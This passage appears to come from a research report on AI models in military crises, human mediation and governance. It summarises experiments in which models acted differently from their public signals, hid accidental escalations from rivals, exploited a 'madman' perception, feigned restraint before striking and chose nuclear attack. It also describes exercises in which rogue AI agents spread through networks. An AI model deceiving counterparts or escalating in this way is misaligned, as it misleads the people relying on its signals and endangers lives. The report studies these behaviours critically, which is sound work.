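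The larger difficulty is that a crisis may have no answer to check. In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer, and each of the two AIs either defended or opposed it. But if the crate held medical equipment, both governments' systems would be wrong, and each could honestly refute the other. Whether the Chinese escort will fire if Americans board the ship is even harder to judge, because it depends on decisions nobody has made yet.

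Secrecy could also remove the truthful side's advantage. GPT-4o could point the COVID-19 judges to a published study, but a military system might rely on an intercepted call that its government refuses to reveal. An outside judge would have to trust the claim without seeing the evidence. Each government also controls what its system argues, so both systems might defend falsehoods when the truth is embarrassing.

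Debate seems more promising for narrow questions of fact within one side's command. For instance, before the strike on the school in Minab, an officer could have had a second system argue that the building was no longer military. The second system would have needed a source other than the outdated target database, because Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from critics that were no better than the judge.

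A correct verdict may also fail to resolve the dispute. Two governments can agree about what a crate contains and still disagree about who may search ships in those waters, in which case they need a mediator more than a judge.

### People and AI as mediators

The direct comparisons of human and AI mediators use a much smaller dispute, between the buyer and seller of a basketball jersey. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong jersey and wants a refund. The seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they have to settle the refund, the reviews and any apologies.

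In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (March 2026), Hale, Kim and colleagues first used transcripts of finished disputes between buyers and sellers. GPT-4 and inexperienced human mediators each wrote a message at the point where they would have stepped in. Of 106 observers, 71 preferred the AI's intervention and 35 the human's. The buyers and sellers never saw these messages, so the vote doesn't measure whether either would have changed the outcome.

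In a second study, Hale and colleagues had people mediate 98 live disputes between other people. Mediators whose behaviour was closer to what GPT-4o would have done got better results. This might mean that the model's approach works, but those mediators may also have paid more attention or had easier disputants.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) then compared live disputes with each kind of mediator and with no mediator.

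| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| Inexperienced human | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Reliably detecting a true gap of 11 points would have required more than 300 disputes in each group. So although observers in the earlier study preferred AI mediation two to one, it hasn't yet clearly produced more agreements.

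The AI mediators suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of their opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for human mediators. For example, one AI proposed that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and pay the postage, and that both sides update their reviews. One human mediator told the two sides only that they would "have to make some compromises". Sellers also showed less negative emotion after an AI mediator's message than before it, while human mediators had no clear effect. But another AI model rated those emotions, and its ratings matched people's only moderately for anger and hardly at all for fear.

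GPT-4o always played the buyer in this experiment, so in the 50 disputes with a human mediator, a person mediated between an AI and another person. This is unusually close to the situation of a human intermediary in an AI conflict. But Hale and Gratch wanted to know how mediation affects people, so they tracked only the human seller's emotions. Their results don't show whether a human mediator could get an AI to change its demands. Calming words may have little effect on an AI that acts angry only because it was instructed to play an angry customer.

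The experiment also produced some disputes between two AIs with a human mediator. If no human seller joined within ten minutes, the software substituted another AI and the mediation went ahead. Hale and Gratch did not analyse these disputes, although they may be among the few records of a person mediating between two AI systems. Comparing them with disputes between two AIs and no mediator would be an easy way to find out whether the mediator had any effect, although results from a dispute about a jersey would tell us little about war.

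Trust played little part in the experiment, because the software assigned the mediators and the disputants could not refuse them. Pakistan and Qatar, by contrast, had to earn their access to both governments before skill in suggesting trade-offs could help them. The software also showed each mediator how much both sides valued the refund, the reviews and an apology. Governments guard such information and have good reason to misstate it. The human mediators could earn a bonus only if the two sides agreed, which gave them much the same motive that makes Kydd's peace-loving neutral hard to believe. They were also beginners, and a professional diplomat might have done much better.

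### When a message from a mediator helps

AI systems respond strongly to mediators in some simple games. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,535 dangerous choices, each with two players and two options. In one, a defence minister and a rival each decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons. Six of the models also played with added text describing one of five kinds of help. Without help, these six made the choice that was best for both sides together 62 per cent of the time. Text describing a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side raised this by 31 percentage points, the largest gain of the five.

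The mediator was only a few lines of text that told the models to trust it. The result shows that models will follow a mediator they consider trustworthy, but not how a real person would gain the trust of two hostile systems. Each model also played against a copy of itself. In the games without help, pairs of different models did 6 points worse on average than these matched pairs.

In the game of chicken, the models crashed 6 per cent of the time without help, 26 per cent when they could exchange messages first and 38 per cent when they had a contract. When a model learned that the other would swerve, it often drove straight on. A human intermediary could cause the same outcome by truthfully telling each government that the other is about to back down. Proposing that both sides stop at the same moment, as Pakistan did in April 2026, would be safer.

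### A mediator that moves for both sides

The mediator can also be a rule. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let AI agents delegate their move in a game to a trusted third party. Unlike a diplomat, this mediator plays the move for them, choosing it based on which other agents have also delegated.

In an example prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The mediator announces that it will cooperate for both sides if both delegate to it. If only one delegates, the mediator will defect for that side. Each side can now cooperate, defect or delegate. A's payoff is listed first.

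| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does at least as well by delegating to the mediator as by choosing for itself, whatever B does. If both delegate, each gets 2 instead of the 1 from mutual defection. But if A is sure that B will defect, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects. Two sides that expect each other to defect can therefore keep defecting even with a perfectly reliable mediator available.

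Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four games of this general type. They compared mediation with three alternatives: contracts, in which agents promise payments that depend on their actions; repeated play against the same partner; and a reputation system, in which partners change but each agent can see its new partner's record. The scores below are averages across the four games, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates).

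| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Contracts | 80 |
| Mediation | 70 |
| Repetition | 59 |
| Reputation | 23 to 32 |
| None | 7 |

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which proposal to use. Older or smaller models often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest, and GPT-4o scored only 24 under mediation. When the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most, scores under contracts, mediation and repetition all reached about 100. Better AI might therefore improve how such arrangements work, as long as the arrangements are sound.

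A mediator of this kind can act within the decision window because it is as fast as the agents. Beforehand, people would write the rule, approve it and check that the machine follows it. The mediator also has far more leverage than any diplomat, because each government has given it control of a weapon or some other capability.

Few governments would do that for an enemy's sake. The mediator must also be willing to defect for A when B refuses to delegate. A neutral country could probably agree to this if defecting means leaving A's cyberweapons in place, but launching them would mean attacking B on A's behalf. Contracts, by contrast, need a court or a bank that can make both sides pay, and a country at war can ignore the court.

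### One shared agent or one for each side

Rivals could go further and share a single AI system, like the joint one Torges prefers. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured how much a shared agent helps when people want different things but have no wish to harm each other. In one task, researchers had to share a limited overnight budget for AI computing. With the model Opus 5, a single agent serving everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate agent, the group achieved 30 per cent if the agents could send messages and 7 per cent if they couldn't.

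Hostile governments would probably not trust a shared agent, but they might not need one. In another task, agents had to book urgent patients into a full clinic. Separate Opus 5 agents succeeded 70.5 per cent of the time and a shared agent 84.3 per cent. With clearer instructions, including a rule to act on information about a patient even when it came from someone else, the separate agents reached 95.3 per cent. Two rivals could likewise keep their own systems and agree on common rules for them, although the clinic's agents had no reason to cheat.

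A third task is the most relevant to a human message-carrier. Groups of people used their own agents to place a shared food order or book a trip, and one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. In nearly every case, someone sent the request to the agent responsible for finalising the order before it acted. But the request was in the material that agent was working from only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. In the other cases, the agent finalised the order before its next chance to read its messages.

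A mediator's ceasefire proposal could likewise arrive in time but go unread. Paliskara and colleagues partly fixed this problem by preventing each agent from completing an order until it had read every waiting message. When they reran failed orders with this block, Opus 5 honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent without it. Telling the agents not to finalise orders early helped less, and some agents still overrode other people's choices.

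Governments could build a similar lock into AI agents that control weapons, so that an agent must process any message from an agreed mediator before it takes an irreversible step. The lock would have to be outside the agent's control, and inspectors would have to confirm that both sides had installed it. One side might try to stall the other's defences by flooding the channel with messages. To prevent this, the two sides could accept messages only from one named mediator, limit how often the mediator may send them, and exempt defences against missiles already in flight.

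## Simulated crises and wargames

The disputes in those experiments were about jerseys, budgets and clinic appointments. Wargames simulate conflicts with higher stakes, in which players make decisions and then face the consequences. Researchers have begun to let AI models play one side or both. These games don't yet include a mediator, but they show how AI systems respond to warnings, accidents and chances to back down, and a mediator would have to work with those responses.

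### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) paired three models as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns. One country had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

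In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then chose a public signal (what it said it would do) and a private action (what it did). Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the next turn. They chose from 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Payne ranked the options on a numerical scale that the models couldn't see.

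The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels on that scale. Each model played 14 times, counting the game against itself twice because it played both sides.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear strike or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
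| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. It did so once, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing said that the side striking first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times through simulated accidents.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The most peaceful option the models chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times (7 per cent of choices). Payne suggests that training may have made giving in harder to learn than escalating, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

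The rules may be a simpler explanation. After each turn, territory shifted toward the side that had escalated further, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that conceded while its rival attacked lost ground immediately. The models also had no option to withdraw on condition that the other side did too, which is roughly what Pakistan proposed to Washington and Tehran in April 2026. They could attach conditions to their public statements, and Payne counts 285 conditional threats, but any actual concession would have been unilateral.

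An intermediary would have had particular trouble with Claude, because its signals became less reliable as the conflict escalated. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. From a nuclear demonstration to a first limited strike, its actions went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time. An intermediary who had earned trust by relaying the early signals would have misled the other side just as the crisis became dangerous.

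### What the 95 per cent refers to

News coverage of the tournament has often repeated the figure of 95 per cent, but Payne uses it for two results. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for signalling in its headline and for tactical nuclear use in a quotation from Payne. Panda and Reddie (2026) write in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that at least one side signalled in 95 per cent of games, but Payne's figure for that is 100 per cent.

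Nuclear weapons were used in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond signalling.

Payne counts every action ranked at or above a tactical strike as nuclear "use", but two of the higher-ranked actions are only threats. The count also seems to include accidents, and an accident could turn a threat against enemy forces into a tactical strike. Some of the 20 games may therefore contain no nuclear strike that a model chose. The figure also comes from only three models playing under one set of rules, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a real crisis involving AI is to turn nuclear.

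### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, but half of those ended in a victory well before the deadline. The wins and losses below exclude games in which a model played itself.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |

GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75 per cent of those with a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. In a contest over mineral rights, it was losing on the final turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then ordered a limited nuclear strike and won the game.

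The deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also had more frightening briefings. One warned that hesitation meant annihilation. Another said that defeat would destroy the government and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

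If deadlines do have this effect, a mediator may achieve more by getting a deadline postponed than by improving the terms. Pakistan's prime minister got a postponement when he asked Trump for two more weeks. But mediators also set deadlines to force a decision, and with a system like GPT-5.2 this could provoke an attack just before the deadline.

In one game, GPT-5.2 built a record of restraint over 18 turns. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing, and GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign on the next turn. A guarantor who had vouched for GPT-5.2 on the basis of those 18 turns would have been badly wrong.

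### Accidents that only one side knew about

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. The model whose action was replaced was told that this was an accident, but its rival saw only the action.

Forty-six accidents occurred across 18 of the 21 games. The models' instructions prompted them to consider explaining accidents in their public statements, but none ever told its rival that an escalation was unintended. The rivals generally responded to the accidents as deliberate aggression. Some models even treated the confusion as an advantage. After one accident, Gemini wrote, "I will leverage this 'madman' perception to solidify my territorial gains".

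An honest explanation might not have worked anyway. Suppose that one in ten sudden escalations is an accident, and that a government would claim an accident whether or not it was true. The rival would then still put the chance of an accident at 10 per cent after hearing the claim. If an intermediary with access to the command records confirmed nine in ten real accidents but also mistook one in twenty deliberate attacks for accidents, their confirmation would raise that chance to 67 per cent.

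The intermediary would need that access before the crisis, since an AI system that hopes to benefit from the confusion won't volunteer to be inspected. The intermediary would also need to work quickly. In Payne's game, the rival chose its next action as soon as the turn ended, so an explanation that arrived two turns later would have come after the rival had responded at least once.

A mediator can explain a stray border attack afterwards, but no explanation could arrive in time for the worst accidents. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into all-out nuclear war, which only a safeguard on the weapons themselves could have prevented.

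### Whether the models or the game caused the escalation

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a similar crisis run by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. The AI players set their own aims and could write any move they liked. They escalated little at first, carrying out some nuclear demonstrations but avoiding war. When the analysts gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without the demonstrations. The analysts then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons.

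League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike in Payne's game, the players had no assigned goals in the first two versions and no fixed list of moves in any of them. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered, and they propose a few hundred runs with one model to find out.

Where a mediator should focus depends on what causes the escalation. If the cause is the AI's assigned goals, a mediator would do best to persuade the leader who wrote them. Getting Red's government to replace "settle the dispute on our terms" with "avoid losing territory" might do more than arguing with Red's AI. If the cause is the list of moves, a mediator could help by proposing options that aren't on it.

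Panda and Reddie suspect that the training data explains these results. The classic texts on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Their private doubts rarely reach the texts that models learn from. Panda and Reddie also object that a game between language models shows how the models behave, while a real nuclear war would still be a contest between people. That is a good reason not to use such games to predict what presidents will do, but it matters less when researchers want to know how an AI system would treat a mediator, because they are then studying the model's own behaviour.

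#### A few words of restraint

Five earlier models, all now obsolete, also tended to escalate when Rivera and colleagues (2024) had them play eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran a version of this game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They added an instruction of fewer than 50 words telling each nation to write private notes on de-escalation before acting. This cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated the occasional nuclear actions. Making the model's output less random cut the score by 48 per cent.

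The experiment had only ten runs of each version, and it didn't measure whether the nations still achieved their goals. All eight nations also had the same instruction. In Payne's tournament, rivals exploited GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games, so a government may not want to restrain its own system alone. It might agree if the other side gave its system the same instruction, and an intermediary could check that both had done so. The hard part, as with any disclosed program, is confirming that the disclosed instructions are the ones in use.

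#### The same model in different tests

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger test from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested how eight models advised real countries in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers and making a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in policy.

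The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not others. If a system recommends a nuclear threat one time in ten, a government that consults it ten times has about a two in three chance of hearing that advice at least once. A mediator may therefore find that a system's position has changed overnight for no reason.

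A small result from Jensen and colleagues is encouraging. They repeated some questions with an extra option, "None of the above", that let the models suggest something else. On arms control, the models chose it over both "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Payne's models could state conditions, but no action on their list depended on what the other side did. A mediator could also carry a conditional offer to the other side.

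The language a model works in can also affect its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power in the last round of a game, when a nuclear launch would guarantee victory and the enemy could not retaliate. When its side was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and changed only the language in which the model had to reason. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Two governments that work in different languages could therefore get different advice from the same model about the same peace proposal.

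GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | Reached that level in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues, escalation questions | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, enemy unable to retaliate | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs |

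These tests measured different things, but they make it hard to call GPT-5.2 either cautious or aggressive. An intermediary who had to vouch for a system would need to see it tested in conditions close to the actual crisis, including its deadline, instructions and working language. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

### Games with people in them

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which human players commanded autonomous weapons. Players gave their weapons more or less autonomy to signal resolve, and the speed of the machines led to unintended escalation. The setting that best showed resolve also left people the least time to correct a mistake. RAND expected machines to be poor at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Today's language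 models interpret diplomatic language far better than the systems of 2020, although Payne's models still misread accidents as aggression.

In 2023, CSIS tested whether people act differently when they don't know how their rival uses AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. CSIS randomly chose which players received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities and which were told only that the capabilities were unknown. Everything else was the same for both groups, and the rival followed a script in which it escalated no matter what the players did.

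The two groups chose similar strategies early in the crisis and saw a similar risk of nuclear war. But with only about 15 players in each group, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. If 50 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other had made some choice, a standard statistical test would have failed to detect the difference more than half the time.

After the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, however, players who didn't know its AI capabilities hit back harder than players who did, hoping that a show of strength would end the fighting. This suggests that an intermediary could help by giving each side a trustworthy account of what the other's systems do and who controls them. Players in the uninformed group had asked for third-party mediation and were willing to slow their operations to make room for diplomacy. The games can't show whether mediation would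 have worked, because the script would have escalated the conflict anyway.

People also seem to vary more than the models that imitate them. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with players simulated by older OpenAI models in a US-China crisis scenario. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and responded strongly to changes in the scenario. Telling a model to play a pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to its choices. These models are obsolete, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but researchers could test whether a current model playing a cautious leader responds to the things that would move a real one.

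#### NATO officers against an AI Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 wargame in which 15 defence attachés and other military representatives from 12 NATO countries played directly against ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model by then, in the role of Russia. In the scenario, Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, under naval escort. When Norway tried to board it, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the United Nations, banned some oil exports and released staged video that made the boarding look like aggression.

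The officers had 30 minutes each turn to agree on a response by majority, and if they failed, the alliance did nothing. Some said the speed of the AI's replies kept them under constant pressure. They also couldn't tell what its goal was. It explained what each move accomplished but not why it chose that move over the alternatives, and it sometimes seemed to keep up the pressure whatever NATO did. A mediator would not know what offer such a system might accept.

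The AI never threatened nuclear war, unlike the models in Payne's tournament, but its instructions included a penalty for escalation. It also never tried sending a private message between leaders. Experts on Russia thought this unrealistic, because Russian leaders have often used such channels. An AI system may not open a channel like the one between Robert Kennedy and the Soviet ambassador in 1962 unless someone tells it the option exists.

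The AI declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform and cited an international treaty on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty provides for no such zones. A neutral expert could have helped with this part of the dispute, since a ruling would have required only the treaty's text.

Wolfe recommends giving future AI adversaries a clear strategic objective so that their behaviour makes more sense. That would help a mediator understand them, but League and Dawson saw nuclear weapons used only after they gave one side an objective. A safer objective might state what the system must protect as well as what it should win.

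### Where leaders lost time in attacks on infrastructure

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, each with different participants. Players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a massive cyberattack. In the first half, nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set about a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through the world's computer networks with no known motive.

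The players' main problem was working out whom they were fighting. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. For example, if Washington retaliated against China for something a rogue AI had done, it would be attacking a country whose help it needed.

Several other things would have slowed them down. The government had few people who could analyse an AI system quickly, because most of that expertise is in private companies. It depended on the owners of the affected networks for information. Nobody had a plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down. Many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible once the agents had spread so far.

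European officials had similar trouble with a less extreme case. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks. They wanted to work with other countries, but negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

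A technical body that several governments trusted could shorten some of these delays. If American and Chinese experts examined the malicious code together in the first days of an attack, both governments would at least start from the same evidence. Such a body would help less if one of the governments had ordered the attack, because that government would have a strong reason to obstruct the investigation.

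Such an attacker may also want the delay itself. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game in July 2026 in which members of the US Congress played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing during a crisis over Taiwan. The agent first closed West Coast ports for three to five days. It later moved to undefended software and tried to corrupt cargo-scheduling data. CSIS concludes that the attacker benefited from the time American leaders needed to work out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking. A mediator who asked both sides to wait three days would have helped this attacker, unless the pause also stopped the cyberattacks.

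None of these exercises timed the delays. The American sessions compressed a week into two hours of discussion, so they help identify what would delay leaders but not for how long.

### What a game with a mediator would need to measure

Researchers could fairly easily add a human mediator to a tournament like Payne's, but they would first have to change the rules, because a mediator has little to offer when the side that escalates further always gains ground. Each side would need moves that take effect only if the other reciprocates, and a settlement would have to be worth more to each than a narrow defeat.

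Researchers should randomly assign each game a human mediator, software that only relays messages, or neither. If the mediator did no better than the software, any benefit would come from having a communication channel, not from what the mediator did with it.

Payne's models already predict their rival's next move each turn. If researchers recorded a prediction before and after each message from the mediator, they could see whether the message changed the AI's prediction and made it more accurate. A mediator whose messages were persuasive but wrong would be helping one side deceive the other, even if the game ended peacefully. In some games, researchers should also let the mediator check which escalations were accidents, to show how much independent information adds to good advice.

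Wargames should run in real time. A skilled mediator might prevent most wars with an hour between moves, but probably none with ten seconds. Researchers could vary the interval to find the point at which a person stops making a difference, a number that no published game provides. They should also count how many actions each AI takes between receiving a proposal and first responding to it.

Another comparison would put a human leader in charge of each AI. Some mediators could talk only to the leaders and others only to the AIs. The sides should be free to ignore or dismiss the mediator, since real governments can. The game should continue for several turns after a settlement, because Beardsley found that mediated agreements between human adversaries often weaken with time.

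About 50 games with a mediator and 50 without would usually be enough to detect whether a mediator reduced the share of games with nuclear use from 95 to 75 per cent. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average, so at five minutes a turn, the 50 mediated games would take about 65 hours. It would be better to have a different mediator in each game, since the result might otherwise depend on one person's talent.

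## Rules and proposals for human control of military and infrastructure AI

Governments have started writing rules without waiting for such experiments. Most of the rules concern a supervisor inside one country. They usually give that person the final decision but rarely specify how much time the person must have or what the person must be able to check. Their legal force ranges from EU law backed by fines to one minister's account of a conversation between two presidents.

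### What Washington and Beijing have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is a political promise with no inspections and no definition of control, and either government could drop it without breaking a treaty.

The US-China promise is also narrow, because it covers only the final decision. If software detects an attack, estimates its size and ranks the responses, and a president picks the top one two minutes later, the president has still made the decision and the promise holds. Britain and France promised to keep people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which also covers the people who inform the leader, such as Petrov or the early-warning teams in the missile timeline. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the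 integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on nuclear command, quotes both promises. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review used language close to the British and French promise, so the United States had promised more on its own than it later agreed with China.

American and Chinese officials had discussed AI more broadly in Geneva in May 2024, in the first talks on the subject between their governments. The talks produced no joint statement, and there was no second round before Biden left office. The Americans raised the safety of advanced AI and China's misuse of it, while the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their technology industry, which Washington would not bargain over. The White House and the State Department sent technology specialists, but a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese team. The nuclear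 promise six months later may have been easier because it placed no burden on either country's AI industry.

The two governments tried again at a summit in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they set up a regular dialogue on AI, which would meet by November. They also agreed to create an incident channel, a standing line on which two governments can warn or question each other about an AI accident or attack. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American announcement uses the term "SI incidents", because President Trump prefers "super intelligence", and the Chinese one uses "AI incidents". Each has only one sentence about the channel, and neither defines an incident or sets a deadline for a reply.

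A hotline helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine calls about minor accidents would at least show each side who answers and how quickly.

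If the channel had existed in the spring of 2026, an American officer could have used it to ask what the Chinese ship was carrying. A denial would have proved little, because the channel, like the 1963 hotline, can carry false messages. The channel would have been more useful for sending the shipping papers or agreeing on a port where a third country could open the crate.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that military decisions made with AI should involve humans, and presented this as one of the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Read literally, the agreement he described goes much further than the 2024 promise, because it also covers conventional weapons. But "involve" could mean anything from watching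 a screen while a system attacks to approving each shot. Unless the two governments define the word, Chinese and American commanders could follow different rules and both believe that they were keeping the agreement.

### Votes and negotiations at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed governments to publish policies ensuring that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution lists "shortened action and response windows" among its concerns but sets no minimum time for a human decision. General Assembly resolutions on such matters don't bind states, even when worded as demands.

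The United Nations resolution received 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which means that China abstained.

Oddly, Britain, France and the United States voted against a principle they had already endorsed. The resolution's scope may be part of the reason, since it covers the whole network that detects an attack and carries orders, as well as the decision to launch. These governments may also object to other countries setting rules for their nuclear forces. The American delegation did explain its vote against a separate resolution on military AI in general, saying it feared that resolution could lead to "a global governance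 regime". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the vote against the nuclear resolution as part of the same outlook.

At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal for human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). These 75 countries have no nuclear weapons, so they have no supervisors of their own to instruct.

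Countries are discussing other autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Support for new rules is broad. In November 2025 a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. A year later, the group counted 163 supporters (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). But the convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

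States held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank over the following days.

| When | What states would do |
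|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The final text leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text. In the last hours, though, it was Russia that held out against the word "negotiate", and its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) also focuses on Russia, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*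 (2026) names both countries.

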